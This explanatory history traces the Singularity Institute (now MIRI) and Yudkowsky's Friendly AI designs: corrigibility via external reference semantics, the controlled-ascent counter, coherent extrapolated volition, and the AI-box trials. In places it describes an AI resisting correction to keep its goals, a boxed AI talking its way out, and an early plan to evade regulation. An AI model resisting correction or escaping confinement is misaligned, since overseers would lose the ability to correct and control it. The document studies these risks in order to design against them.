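# The first organisations for safe and friendly AI: what they set out to do, and how their mission fared as AI developers began to race

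## Where did the first organisation for safe AI come from, and what was it for?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, whose staff try to prevent artificial intelligence from causing human extinction. It opened in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name in January 2013. By its own account, MIRI was the first organisation to work on the goals of superhuman AI as a technical problem. Researchers now call that problem alignment, which means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its makers, or humanity, intend. Other research groups, funders and campaigners have since taken up the problem, while a handful of companies compete to build more capable AI.

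The founders at first wanted to build a superhuman AI themselves, as soon as they could, because they thought it was humanity's best chance of surviving the century's other technologies. Within a few years they came to believe that such an AI might itself kill everyone.

### The intelligence explosion and the Singularity

The British statistician I. J. Good had set out the founders' central idea thirty-five years earlier, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that a machine that far outdid the cleverest human at every intellectual task could also design better machines than any human could, since designing machines is an intellectual task. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people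 ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restates the argument as a chain in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. But a machine that is better than humans at designing machines might not be able to improve on its own design repeatedly by a useful margin. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the intelligence explosion may stall. Good described a plausible mechanism for the explosion but didn't estimate its speed.

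Good also argued for both caution and haste. In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) said that the explosion might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and concluded that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Yet his 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The Singularity Institute adopted both arguments.

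Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name, the Singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He used the name for the point at which minds smarter than human ones arise and humans can no longer predict what follows, because every model they have comes from a world run by humans. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up", from people merging closely with their machines, or from biologists improving the brain. Amplifying human intelligence, he thought, would probably be easier than building a mind from nothing.

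Vinge was much less cheerful than his later admirers. He listed the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility, and not the scariest. He also doubted that the obvious precautions would work. He compared locking the machine up to putting a person under house arrest with jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Building in rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it less able than an unrestricted rival, so competition would favour the dangerous version. Laws against building such machines would fail too, because the military and economic advantage is so large that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. But people would still be free to set the initial conditions. Anyone who accepted these arguments had a reason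 to want the right people to build the first superhuman AI.

Readers in 2000 had reason to doubt that the Singularity was coming. Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted an estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assumed. If the minority was right, the hardware might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and the Singularity might never come. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in the Singularity to belief in the Christian Rapture. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history by researchers sympathetic to the field, calls Rees's scepticism perfectly reasonable because nobody had yet offered a formal framework or observations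 to support such grand claims.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. A seed AI starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself, then use its improved mind to redesign itself again. In a hard takeoff, this process carries a single AI from about human level to superintelligence too fast for anyone to react. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's founding researcher, treated something like this as his default scenario. Burden et al. quote him as saying that the first self-improving AI to pass human level would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. If a hard takeoff posed such a risk, humanity's future could depend largely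 on one piece of software, which helps to explain why a handful of people with almost no money thought they could decide that future.

### The mailing lists and the Foresight Institute

Most AI scientists of the 1990s ignored these ideas. The people who did pay attention were largely transhumanists, who hold that humans should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and the size of the brain. They gathered mainly on the mailing list of the Extropy Institute. Two graduate students had started the institute with no money, one of its founders recalled in a comment at Roots of Progress. The economist Robin Hanson and Hal Finney, later a Bitcoin pioneer, took part in the list's discussions. So did Bostrom and the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history of the Oxford institute where both later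 worked.

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, was part of this world. He had written his first essay on the Singularity at seventeen and a design sketch for a self-improving AI at eighteen or nineteen. In March 1999 he launched a mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the Singularity about rather than just discuss it. Another list, SL4, opened in February 2000. It was named after "Shock Level Four", the highest level on a scale of how strange a future a person can contemplate without alarm.

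The other two founders also came from the Extropians' mailing list. In *Introducing another Atkins*, Sabine Atkins (2000) told its members that she had subscribed since the end of 1998, had met her husband Brian on the list, and had moved from Germany to the United States in July 2000, the month the three founders set up the Institute.

Yudkowsky's other affiliation was the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson had set up in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines atom by atom. Yudkowsky (2000) signed *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, his May 2000 announcement of a new version of his AI design, as both a member of the Extropy Institute and a Senior Associate of Foresight. Foresight showed how a small charity could work on a technology that did not yet exist. Its people thought that nanotechnology was coming and could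 do immense good or immense harm, so they encouraged it while writing safety guidelines for its developers. The Singularity Institute copied this method in June 2001, when it published guidelines on Friendly AI, its term for AI whose own goals lead it to benefit and not harm humans.

### The plan and the founding

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky posted *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a document of about 400 kilobytes, to the lists. It proposed an institute, a budget and a sequence of technologies that would end in a seed AI. The target date was 2010, though 2005 would be better.

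The reason for the hurry was nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought AI was the best candidate for creating the Singularity, and nanotechnology the invention most likely to wipe out the human race, above all through war. "To win, we need to create an AI," he wrote. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology." The first organisation for safe AI therefore began by racing against nanotechnology, not other AI developers, and it saw AI as the way to save humanity. If nanotechnology came first, the fallback was to get some people into survival stations in space, where somebody could eventually code an AI.

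The technical route ran through ordinary software. Yudkowsky thought a mind too complex for any one team to write, and wanted volunteers to build the core of it as open-source code, as they had built the Linux operating system. To attract them he would begin with something mundane and profitable: AI that helps programmers to find bugs and cut costs. Businesses would adopt it, an industry would grow up around it, and the industry would pay for better versions. Source code suited the purpose in another way, since an AI that is good at improving programs is on the road to improving itself. (AI did become a programming tool in the end, by methods that have nothing to do with this design.)

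The passages on opposition are the most startling today, because MIRI now wants AI development to stop. Yudkowsky advised supporters to resist attempts to regulate AI, or else to evade the regulations. He said the project should keep copies of its work offshore, be ready to move to Australia or China, and bear in mind that it might have to go underground. He described a "nightmare scenario" in which the seed AI is nearly ready to run and the institute's own board of directors loses its nerve. Later safety advocates put a good deal of effort into creating boards with the power to hold back in this way.

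Yudkowsky looked at Foresight for a sense of scale. It had spent $404,000 in 1997 and listed eleven staff. He guessed that $100,000 would get the work started and that $300,000 would keep it going for at least three years, with one programmer working on tools and himself on the AI. With $100 million to $1 billion, the institute "should definitely be able to make it to the Singularity". He also wrote that he was extremely reluctant to act as founder and thought he had the wrong personality for the job.

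Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, according to the online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By September, Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the plan obsolete. He now believed that a seed AI would need fewer resources than he had thought, so the industry might be unnecessary, and a private research team could do the work without open-source volunteers. This made the project more feasible for three people, but it also removed most of the outsiders who might have noticed a mistake.

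One part of the old plan, a new programming language called Flare, survived for a while. Flare programs and their data would share a single format, XML, to which anyone can add notes and labels. In KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001), Yudkowsky explained the hope that an AI written in such a language could inspect and modify its own source code. The Institute made large claims for the project, and the foreword to Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) is titled "Earth needs Flare". Samantha Atkins, a programmer on the Extropians list, objected that XML exists to carry data between systems and that she could scarcely think of a more crippled way to write something as sophisticated as a superintelligence. Yudkowsky (2001) answered in *Re: PROJ: Flare* that the existing choices were plain text or the decades-old language LISP. A volunteer, Dmitriy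 Myshkin, took charge in July 2001. The Institute cancelled the project in 2003, with its first tangible product unfinished.

The rest of the early programme was mostly writing. Yudkowsky also ran a few "AI box" trials as a rough test of Vinge's point about confinement. He played a captive AI, and a volunteer gatekeeper tried not to let him out. He talked his way out in March 2002, July 2002 and August 2005. Three conversations between humans are weak evidence about machines, but they are a reason not to be sure that a gatekeeper would never give in.

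Money stayed scarce. An encyclopedia entry reposted as *Singularity Institute* (2011) describes the Institute as working mainly over the internet, funded by gifts from transhumanists and futurists. It could take tax-deductible donations from April 2001. Three years later, it was using its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), to look for donors to match a $10,000 grant for Yudkowsky's work. No single appeal raised the sum given in the plan as the cost of getting started until the winter of 2005–2006, when the investor Peter Thiel matched gifts up to $100,000.

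### When the aim changed

Accounts of the Institute agree that it first tried to speed up AI and later tried to make it safe, but they disagree about when it changed. MIRI dates the change to 2000–2003, while encyclopedias often give 2005. Burden et al. write that it is not clear exactly when the change occurred. The tax forms seem to rule out any change, because the purpose given for the first year already includes the word "Friendly".

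| Period | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2000, before the founding | Build a seed AI by 2010, ahead of nanotechnological war | Yudkowsky's plan |
| July 2000, in hindsight | Accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI | MIRI's own history |
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | US tax forms, as given in the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* |
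| April 2001 | Study seed AI and Friendly AI; in the long term, "directly implement the Singularity" | Announcement of tax-exempt status |
| Today | Help prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence | MIRI |

The word on the tax form may record what the founders thought in the spring of 2001, not what they thought on 27 July 2000, because a charity fills in its form for a given year after that year has ended, and the Institute received its tax-exempt status only in April 2001. By then friendliness was plainly on its agenda. The announcement of its new status, preserved in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, lists Friendly AI among the Institute's subjects and reports that it was beginning to "evangelize" the idea to other AI projects. A draft of *Creating Friendly AI* appeared the same month. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001)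 asks whether a superhuman mind would act benevolently and how to design one that would. Either way, the Institute took up friendliness before 2005. It moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and the encyclopedias may well have confused the two events.

A person can be concerned with making AI friendly without believing that unfriendly AI is the likely result. Yudkowsky had earlier argued on moral grounds for building superintelligence quickly. If there are moral truths, he reasoned, a superintelligence will be better than humans at discovering them, and will act on them. If there are none, a world in which the AI kills everyone is no worse than any other. Both parts of the argument are flawed. A mind can know what is right without caring about it, and people who doubt that moral truths exist can still strongly prefer to stay alive.

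In his essay *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky described how he came to see the first hole in his reasoning. By his account, he retreated slowly during 2001, recommending Friendly AI as a precaution without quite believing that a superintelligence could devote itself to something as pointless as paperclips. He changed his mind because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical device that forces certain outcomes to happen. The device had no mind and did not evolve, yet like human intelligence and natural selection, it narrowed the future to a small range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimisation process.

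On this view, an AI needs a model that links possible actions to their results, and a ranking of those results, called a utility function. It then takes the action whose expected result ranks highest. This process works the same way whatever the ranking favours. A more intelligent AI has a better model and searches more widely, so it is better at bringing about the results it ranks highest, but the extra intelligence does not improve the ranking. Yudkowsky then re-examined the goal system he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing. It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools: computers with no programs to run, and stored energy with no use.

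The memoir places the ideas around 2002, but its author warns that he is unsure of the order of events, "let alone what year". A reader who had followed the work at the time replied that most of it happened about a year earlier, and remembered intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out. MIRI's range of 2000–2003 is about as precise as the evidence allows.

Some commenters on the essay in 2008 thought he had overcorrected. One, who signed himself Roko, objected that human minds do not maximise a fixed score, that he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds drift towards doing so, and that tidy mathematics was no reason to build a mind that did. Burden et al. make the related point that humans are the most generally intelligent species known, yet are not obviously maximisers of anything. This is a good objection to the claim that every advanced AI will be a single-minded optimiser.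 It is a much less effective objection to the weaker claim that intelligence does not guarantee good aims, which was enough to undermine the original plan because that plan relied on the AI to work out the right thing to do by itself.

For at least three years after Yudkowsky changed his mind, the Institute's official aim was still to build a self-improving AI, though now a Friendly one. The purpose on its tax forms began with the word "create" until 2006. Burden et al. cannot date the Institute's later shift from building a safe superintelligence to working on the safety of whatever anyone builds.

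## What did "Friendly AI" mean?

The Singularity Institute wrote "Friendly" with a capital F to mark it as a technical term. In *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length design from June 2001, Yudkowsky required an AI to stay Friendly however far it advanced beyond human level. This ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI is unintelligent or believes something false.

Roughly, a Friendly AI would do what people asked unless doing so harmed someone else, and would not hurt, kill or alter anyone against their will. Yudkowsky did not think writing such lists was the main task. A programmer could try to get particular decisions right, or build an AI able to learn what is right, but he thought the problem unique to Friendly AI was building one that wants to learn it. The programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, and an AI that wanted to get things right could help find them.

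He also planned for bad circumstances. He pointed out that someone forecasting a toll bridge's income plays safe by assuming half the expected traffic, while the bridge's engineer plays safe by assuming ten times the expected traffic. Like the engineer, he assumed a hard takeoff lasting weeks or hours, an AI with nanotechnology of its own, and makers who had got their basic philosophy wrong. Nobody has built an AI to this design, so the case for it rests only on argument.

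### Laws and restraints

The best-known proposal for safe machines came from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. His Three Laws of Robotics require a robot, in order of priority, to avoid harming people, to obey them and to protect itself. Yudkowsky thought that such laws would fail in an AI able to rewrite its own code. If a law conflicts with what the AI otherwise wants, the AI has a reason to remove it. The programmers must then add an inhibition to protect the law, another to protect the inhibition, and more to stop the AI from finding ways around them. Each new ability the AI gains becomes a threat to its programmers. Yudkowsky called this the "Adversarial Swamp". He also wrote that "if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost", and so thought that such safeguards come into play too late.

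In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) added that a short list of laws leaves out most of what people care about. Humans have hundreds of drives. Even if programmers could copy ten of them into an AI, it would sacrifice the rest whenever they got in the way. It might, for example, keep everybody from harm by taking away their liberty.

His alternative was an AI with no wish to break the rules. He argued in 2001 that Gandhi was free to become cruel but did not, because he cared about people and they would have suffered. In the same way, an AI that cares about people will reject an edit that would make it stop caring, because it will see that the edit would do harm. This is a good reason to expect an AI to keep its goals, but it is an equally good reason to expect an AI with bad goals to keep them. Much of the design deals with that difficulty.

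### A single supergoal

In the design, Friendliness is the AI's only supergoal, the only goal that has value in itself. Everything else, including learning, improving its code and staying in existence, is a subgoal, which has value only as long as the AI predicts it will lead to Friendliness. A better AI could help people more, so self-improvement inherits some of the value of helping people. If the AI learns that an improvement would help nobody, the improvement loses its value at once, and nothing has to overrule it.

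The question people most often asked Yudkowsky was whether the subgoals might overthrow the supergoal. Suppose a user asks the AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was unsolved in 2001. To get more computing power for the proof, the AI converts the solar system into computers, killing everyone in the process. He answered that a Friendly AI would see no value in this plan, because it wanted the proof only to help the user, who is now dead. The disaster would happen only if a programmer made the proof itself the supergoal, which would remove the reason for wanting it. He thought that people who worry about "controlling" AI often propose this kind of thing.

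The argument is sound for an AI whose goals form a clear hierarchy. It assumes that programmers can write such a hierarchy and know what is in it. Today's developers train AI models on examples and rewards instead of writing out each goal, so they cannot look up which goal ranks highest.

### Instructions as evidence

An AI with fixed supergoals has a reason to resist correction. For example, it might have three supergoals, and its programmers might try to delete the third. The AI predicts that it will pursue all three if it stops the programmers, and only two if it does not. Judged by its current goals, stopping them is better, even if the third goal was a typing error.

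Yudkowsky therefore proposed what he called external reference semantics. The AI would treat its current description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside its own mind, and whatever the programmers typed as evidence about that thing. Editing the description would not change what Friendliness is, just as deciding to think of the sky as green does not change the sky.

He worked an example with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The AI starts out 90 per cent sure that a certain action is Friendly. It also has a view of how often the programmers comment on actions and how often they get them wrong. Imagine 100,000 possible worlds that fit these beliefs:

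| | Programmer types "Friendly" | Programmer types "unFriendly" | Programmer types nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds where the action is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| Worlds where it is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| New probability that it is Friendly | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% |

A single typed remark from a programmer nearly settles whether an action is good or bad, even against a strong prior opinion. Silence counts slightly in the action's favour, because programmers are more likely to speak up about a bad action.

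The AI's doubt also gives it a reason to stay correctable. If an outcome has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, then the outcome has an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly. In most decisions this doubt lowers the score of every option equally, so it doesn't change the AI's choice. It matters when one option would cut the AI off from its programmers, because the AI would then be stuck with a description that may be wrong. The AI therefore accepts correction to find the right answer, and needs no separate command to obey.

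The scheme is circular, since the AI believes the programmers know about Friendliness because they told it so. Yudkowsky admitted this and argued that the circularity does no harm if the programmers really are reliable. But their reassurances cannot remove a doubt that the AI has formed independently. If it reads about human nature and estimates a 0.2 per cent chance that the programmers are deceiving themselves, its trust in their word will never exceed 99.8 per cent. If it caught them in a deliberate lie, it might discard nearly everything they had taught it.

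A more serious problem arises once the AI can predict everything its programmers would tell it. Hearing it from them then adds no information, so the AI loses its incentive to keep them in charge just as it becomes most powerful. Yudkowsky hoped that by then it would act on whatever they would have said for good reasons.

### Errors in the design itself

External reference semantics lets the AI correct its description of Friendliness, but the programmers may also have made mistakes in the mechanism that does the correcting. To handle such mistakes, Yudkowsky proposed causal validity semantics, in which the AI sees its own code as the result of a chain of causes that began with its programmers' intentions, and corrects any errors introduced along the way.

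His example is a typing slip. An AI means to type "friendly", but something interferes and "frqendly" appears. The AI deletes the q and carries on, rather than adopting the q as its new purpose. It can deal in the same way with a bug in its code, a bit flipped by radiation, or a false belief that led a programmer to choose a bad design. To teach the idea, a programmer might type "You have been Fierndly", correct the word, and explain that her finger slipped, so that the AI learns to distinguish what she meant from what she typed. Later, according to a summary of the book on the Alignment Forum website, she can correct a mistake in her thinking, and the AI can learn from that too.

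The underlying rule is that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. Suppose the AI concludes that its makers' whole philosophy was fundamentally wrong. Its own purpose came from them, so it must doubt that purpose too, and has no grounds for adopting one of its own. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could correct a mistake all its programmers shared, and even replace his design with a better one.

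But the rule needs a valid cause to start from. Far enough back in the chain of causes there are only chemicals, which have no intentions, and Yudkowsky admitted that he was "still slightly shaky" on this part. Deciding what counts as an error is also difficult. A stray q is easy to recognise, but it is much harder to say whether a programmer's religious upbringing is part of what she really intends or interferes with it.

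### Injunctions and the controlled ascent

A young AI that does not yet understand Friendliness well also needs rules of thumb. Yudkowsky uses "injunction" to mean a rule that the AI follows even when its own judgement of a particular case goes against it, like a traveller's rule of always leaving early for the airport. An ethical injunction allows no exceptions, because the AI is more likely to break it by mistake than for a good reason. His example is that the AI should never hide its thoughts or actions from its programmers. A young AI that sees a good reason to deceive them has most likely gone wrong. Unlike a robot under Asimov's laws, it can understand why the rule exists, because it knows that it may be stupid or damaged.

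A superintelligence might sometimes be right to break such a rule, but it would have to know that it had become intelligent enough, and a malfunctioning AI could easily reach the same conclusion about itself. Yudkowsky answered that evolution gave humans the habit of overrating themselves, and that an AI would not have it. He had no AI to test this on, and one that learned from human writing might pick up the habit.

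Yudkowsky's most practical proposal, the controlled ascent, deals with an AI that improves itself too fast for its makers to keep up. When the computer scientist Douglas Lenat first switched on Eurisko, a program that could revise its own rules, the only safeguard was that it was incapable of runaway self-improvement. Yudkowsky was disturbed that he knew of nobody who had considered it a risk. By contrast, the physicists of the Manhattan Project had calculated whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, even though they allegedly put the chance at only three in a million.

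For a program like Eurisko he proposed a counter. He imagined a program that makes about 1,000 improvements on an ordinary day, such as a better rule of thumb or a successful change to a setting. The programmers look it over daily and confirm that all is well, which clears the count. If 50,000 improvements pile up unobserved, about fifty days' worth, either something unusual is happening or everyone is on holiday. In an AI advanced enough to have goals of its own, the count changes how much the AI values further growth:

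| Unobserved improvements | Value of a further step of growth | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50,000 | +1,000 | Carries on |
| Past 50,000 | −100 | Stops whatever serves only its growth, and calls the programmers |
| Past 51,000 | −10,000 | Goes into stasis until they arrive |

Suppose a task is worth 500 and the AI cannot do it without learning something. With the −100 penalty the task is still worth doing, but with the −10,000 penalty it is not, so the AI stops. For a fairly young AI, he added ordinary code that saves everything and shuts the program down at 51,050, in case the goals fail to work.

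Yudkowsky put the thresholds into the AI's goals so that it would stop willingly. Self-improvement is only a subgoal, worth +1,000 because a better AI would probably help people more. The programmers tell the AI that too much growth without outside guidance may produce an AI that is no longer Friendly. Past 50,000, this danger outweighs the expected benefit, so the value of further self-improvement turns negative. The AI keeps the improvements it has already made, since those are still worth having. It has no motive to disable the counter, because stopping now serves the same supergoal that growth did.

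The numbers are illustrative, and Yudkowsky knew that the counter was crude. It counts a trivial adjustment the same as a brilliant discovery, and an AI might reach general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. The pause also had to be temporary. He doubted that any sound set of goals could justify a permanent delay, or a string of short ones that the AI judged to be a loss of nerve. He had worried about his own board in the same terms the year before.

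### Coherent extrapolated volition

None of these mechanisms defines Friendliness. In 2001 Yudkowsky's provisional answer was to look at what nearly all humans have in common. By 2004 he had turned this into a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree.

Yudkowsky meant CEV to address only the problem of choosing something good for an AI to do, which he separated from two others. The hardest was to specify any target at all that would not lead the AI to wipe out humanity. For example, programmers who trained an AI to make people smile might get one that filled the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The easiest, which he thought relatively straightforward in theory, was to keep an AI's target the same while the AI rewrote itself. He feared that the problem of choosing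 something good would absorb everyone's attention, because it was the most fun to argue about. On the SL4 mailing list, he began charging people $10, paid to the Institute, for 48 hours of speculating about what CEV would produce.

Yudkowsky introduced coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfil his request without helping him. Fred would choose box B if he knew the facts, and Yudkowsky called this choice his "volition". CEV extends the idea to everyone and to much harder questions. The AI would try to work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish to be, and had grown up further together.

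A person's wish to be better can completely change what the AI counts as their volition. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified at the plan, so the AI does not count the murder as part of his volition.

Such predictions can go wrong, and Yudkowsky offered three rough measures of how far to trust them:

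- Spread is unpredictability. The AI may be able to say only that Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred will not want the banana if he gets it, and will complain if he does not.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present Fred. He would accept box B at once, but might need years of education to accept some other conclusion, and might find a third incomprehensible.

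The AI then looks for agreement between people, and again it does more than count how many want something. A wish carries more weight if people hold it strongly and clearly. If 60 per cent of humanity have a weak and muddled preference for something, and 10 per cent have a strong and clear preference against it, the 10 per cent may prevail. For example, if each opponent's wish weighed seven times as much as each supporter's, the opponents would win by 70 to 60. The result depends on these weights, but Yudkowsky gave no formula for them and did not say how anyone should measure them.

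He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to forbid something than to bring something about. Forbidding something rules out only a few possible futures, while a mistake in steering everyone towards a specific outcome does far more harm because it closes off most of the others. An 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand, would be a poor reason to make people eat it now, but a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying the world's supply. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

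Within two days of writing this, Yudkowsky demoted the rules about agreement. If nothing can change without broad consent, neither can the rules for making changes, and the programmers' first attempt may become permanent. He now saw CEV mainly as a starting procedure for finding out what procedure humanity would prefer and then replacing itself with that one. The rules about "yes" and "no" might return later if people wanted them.

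### Would people's wishes agree?

CEV works only if people's wishes converge when they know and think more. Yudkowsky expected some convergence because many disagreements rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, and others on impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, since Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while wishes for everyone's good, like those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up.

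This last argument may show that hatred will not dominate the total, but it does not show that people of goodwill agree about what to do. Two people who love all humanity can disagree completely about abortion. Further thought does not reliably resolve such disagreements either, since moral philosophers have thought about these questions more than most people and still disagree.

Yudkowsky based his belief that most people wish to be better on intuition, which he called worthless as reasoning. He saw a real possibility that 80 per cent of humanity would turn out to be selfish and vote to disenfranchise the rest. If no common wishes emerged, he said, the AI should report that humanity does not want anything in this sense, and the attempt should fail visibly. This would be honest, but it would leave the builders without a goal to give the AI.

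### Who chooses the starting procedure?

Someone has to write the first procedure for working out what humanity wants, and Yudkowsky accepted that the choice of procedure could have enormous effects. Different starting points might lead to different final arrangements, each best by its own standard. To test for fairness, he imagined that programmers from al-Qaeda were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would not want them to write their own morality into it, so he concluded that he should not write in his. He would tell them to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, and he meant to do the same.

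This is a good argument against programmers who favour themselves, but a fair-minded programmer would still have to decide how far to extrapolate, how much weight to give a strong wish, and whether chimpanzees count. Yudkowsky would have started with living humans and let them decide about chimpanzees later, which already gives humans the deciding vote.

Christian Rovner, a self-described pure libertarian, objected that under CEV a majority could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky replied that people can vote to replace a collective procedure with one that leaves each person alone, but the reverse is impossible, so the collective version is the cautious place to start. He said that writing in a list of rights himself would be taking over the world, and he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. But a collective procedure can also do things that nobody can undo. If 80 per cent of people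 disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, later votes will not help those excluded.

His remaining safeguard was a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it, and who would therefore hold a veto over everyone's future. The programmers could have the power to stop the process but not to direct it. He would allow them perhaps three attempts at a starting procedure, because if they kept trying until they liked the outcome, they would in effect be choosing it.

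Samantha Atkins, who had criticised the Flare language, asked why humanity should not improve itself instead of receiving a solution from outside. Yudkowsky replied that the Institute's programmers and donors were human, so humanity would be solving its own problem "on a highly abstract level". This answer is weak, because very few people belonged to the Institute or gave it money, and nobody else had asked them to act.

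### Can anyone prove that an AI is friendly?

Shane Legg, a researcher who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued in 2006 that nobody could prove a sufficiently powerful AI friendly. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, gives this view some support. It states that no general method can establish, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. Yudkowsky answered arguments of this type by saying that engineers do not have to deal with every possible program. They can choose one they understand, as chip designers do when they build a chip that multiplies correctly.

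The reply answers the objection based on the theorem, but benefiting humanity, unlike multiplication, has no exact definition. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose praise for the 2001 design appears at the front of *Creating Friendly AI*, had also come to doubt by 2010 that a provably friendly AI was feasible. He expected people to learn more about the ethics of such machines by building and studying simple ones.

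A proof can also establish the wrong thing. Yudkowsky himself listed, among the ways to wipe out humanity, an AI that keeps its target through every self-modification with almost complete certainty when its makers have misunderstood what the target means. He had called keeping the target fixed relatively straightforward, but it later occupied MIRI's mathematicians for years. He did not promise perfect safety. In 2001 he asked only that the safety gained by waiting longer be small compared with the dangers of waiting, such as nanotechnological war. In 2004 his rule was to trust no part of the system until he had seen that part work better than he did. The problem with this rule is that it requires a person to judge the performance of something more capable than they are.

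### From "friendly" to "alignment"

Yudkowsky soon gave up on the details of his early work. In 2004 he wrote that everything he had tried to write in the past three years, a period that includes *Creating Friendly AI*, was out of date with his thinking by the time he published it. He said his first attempt at the theory had not come close to being right, though he could still see the foundations of CEV in it. He also declared the new essay obsolete in its own text and said he might scrap CEV altogether in 2005.

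The word "friendly" lasted about ten years longer. In 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called for AI that is provably aligned with human values, and MIRI named its research agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. "Alignment" soon became the usual term. It was less likely to be mistaken for a description of a pleasant companion. Yudkowsky had said at the outset that "Friendly" did not imply a copy of the human instinct for friendship.

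Much of the substance of Friendly AI carried over into alignment research. Researchers still ask how an AI's goals can survive as it becomes more capable, how to avoid the equivalent of smiley faces, and how to build an AI that accepts correction. But they have largely dropped the hostility to restraint. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who thought in terms of "controlling" an AI should lose their licence to work on one. Researchers now study how to monitor and contain AI models that may not share their makers' goals.

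The change also removed a promise about whom the AI would serve. A Friendly AI was to benefit humanity in general, and Yudkowsky insisted that a mature one would give its programmers' requests no more weight than anyone else's. "Alignment" leaves open whose intentions the AI should match. An AI that did exactly what its al-Qaeda programmers intended would be aligned with them but not Friendly.

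## What did the early groups expect of competition between developers?

Who builds the first superhuman AI largely determines whose intentions it serves. Yudkowsky discussed this in the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*. He had earlier worried only that nanotechnology would arrive before AI, but by 2001 he also worried that another team might build an AI first without trying to make it friendly. He thought careful projects could stay ahead if they hurried, and that governments would probably make things worse.

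### Cheap computers and careless rivals

Yudkowsky's argument starts with hardware. In March 2001 a single chip did about a billion operations a second, and the figure was doubling every couple of years. He argued that a team with more computing power needs to understand less, because it can use brute force to find what it cannot work out. He pictured the intelligence needed to build an AI as a line, far above human level in 2001 but slowly sinking, and the AI projects of the day as peaks of different heights below it. The first project to succeed would be the highest peak, because the line would reach it first.

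Yudkowsky assumed that a theory of Friendliness would stay equally hard to work out as computers got faster, since more computing power does not obviously help. He thought that, at first, anyone clever enough to build an AI should also be clever enough to make it Friendly. If the world waited too long, people who could never make an AI safe would be able to build one. With a huge surplus of computing power, any good hacker could build an AI, or somebody could build one by accident. He concluded that Friendly AI should come as soon as possible after AI becomes feasible.

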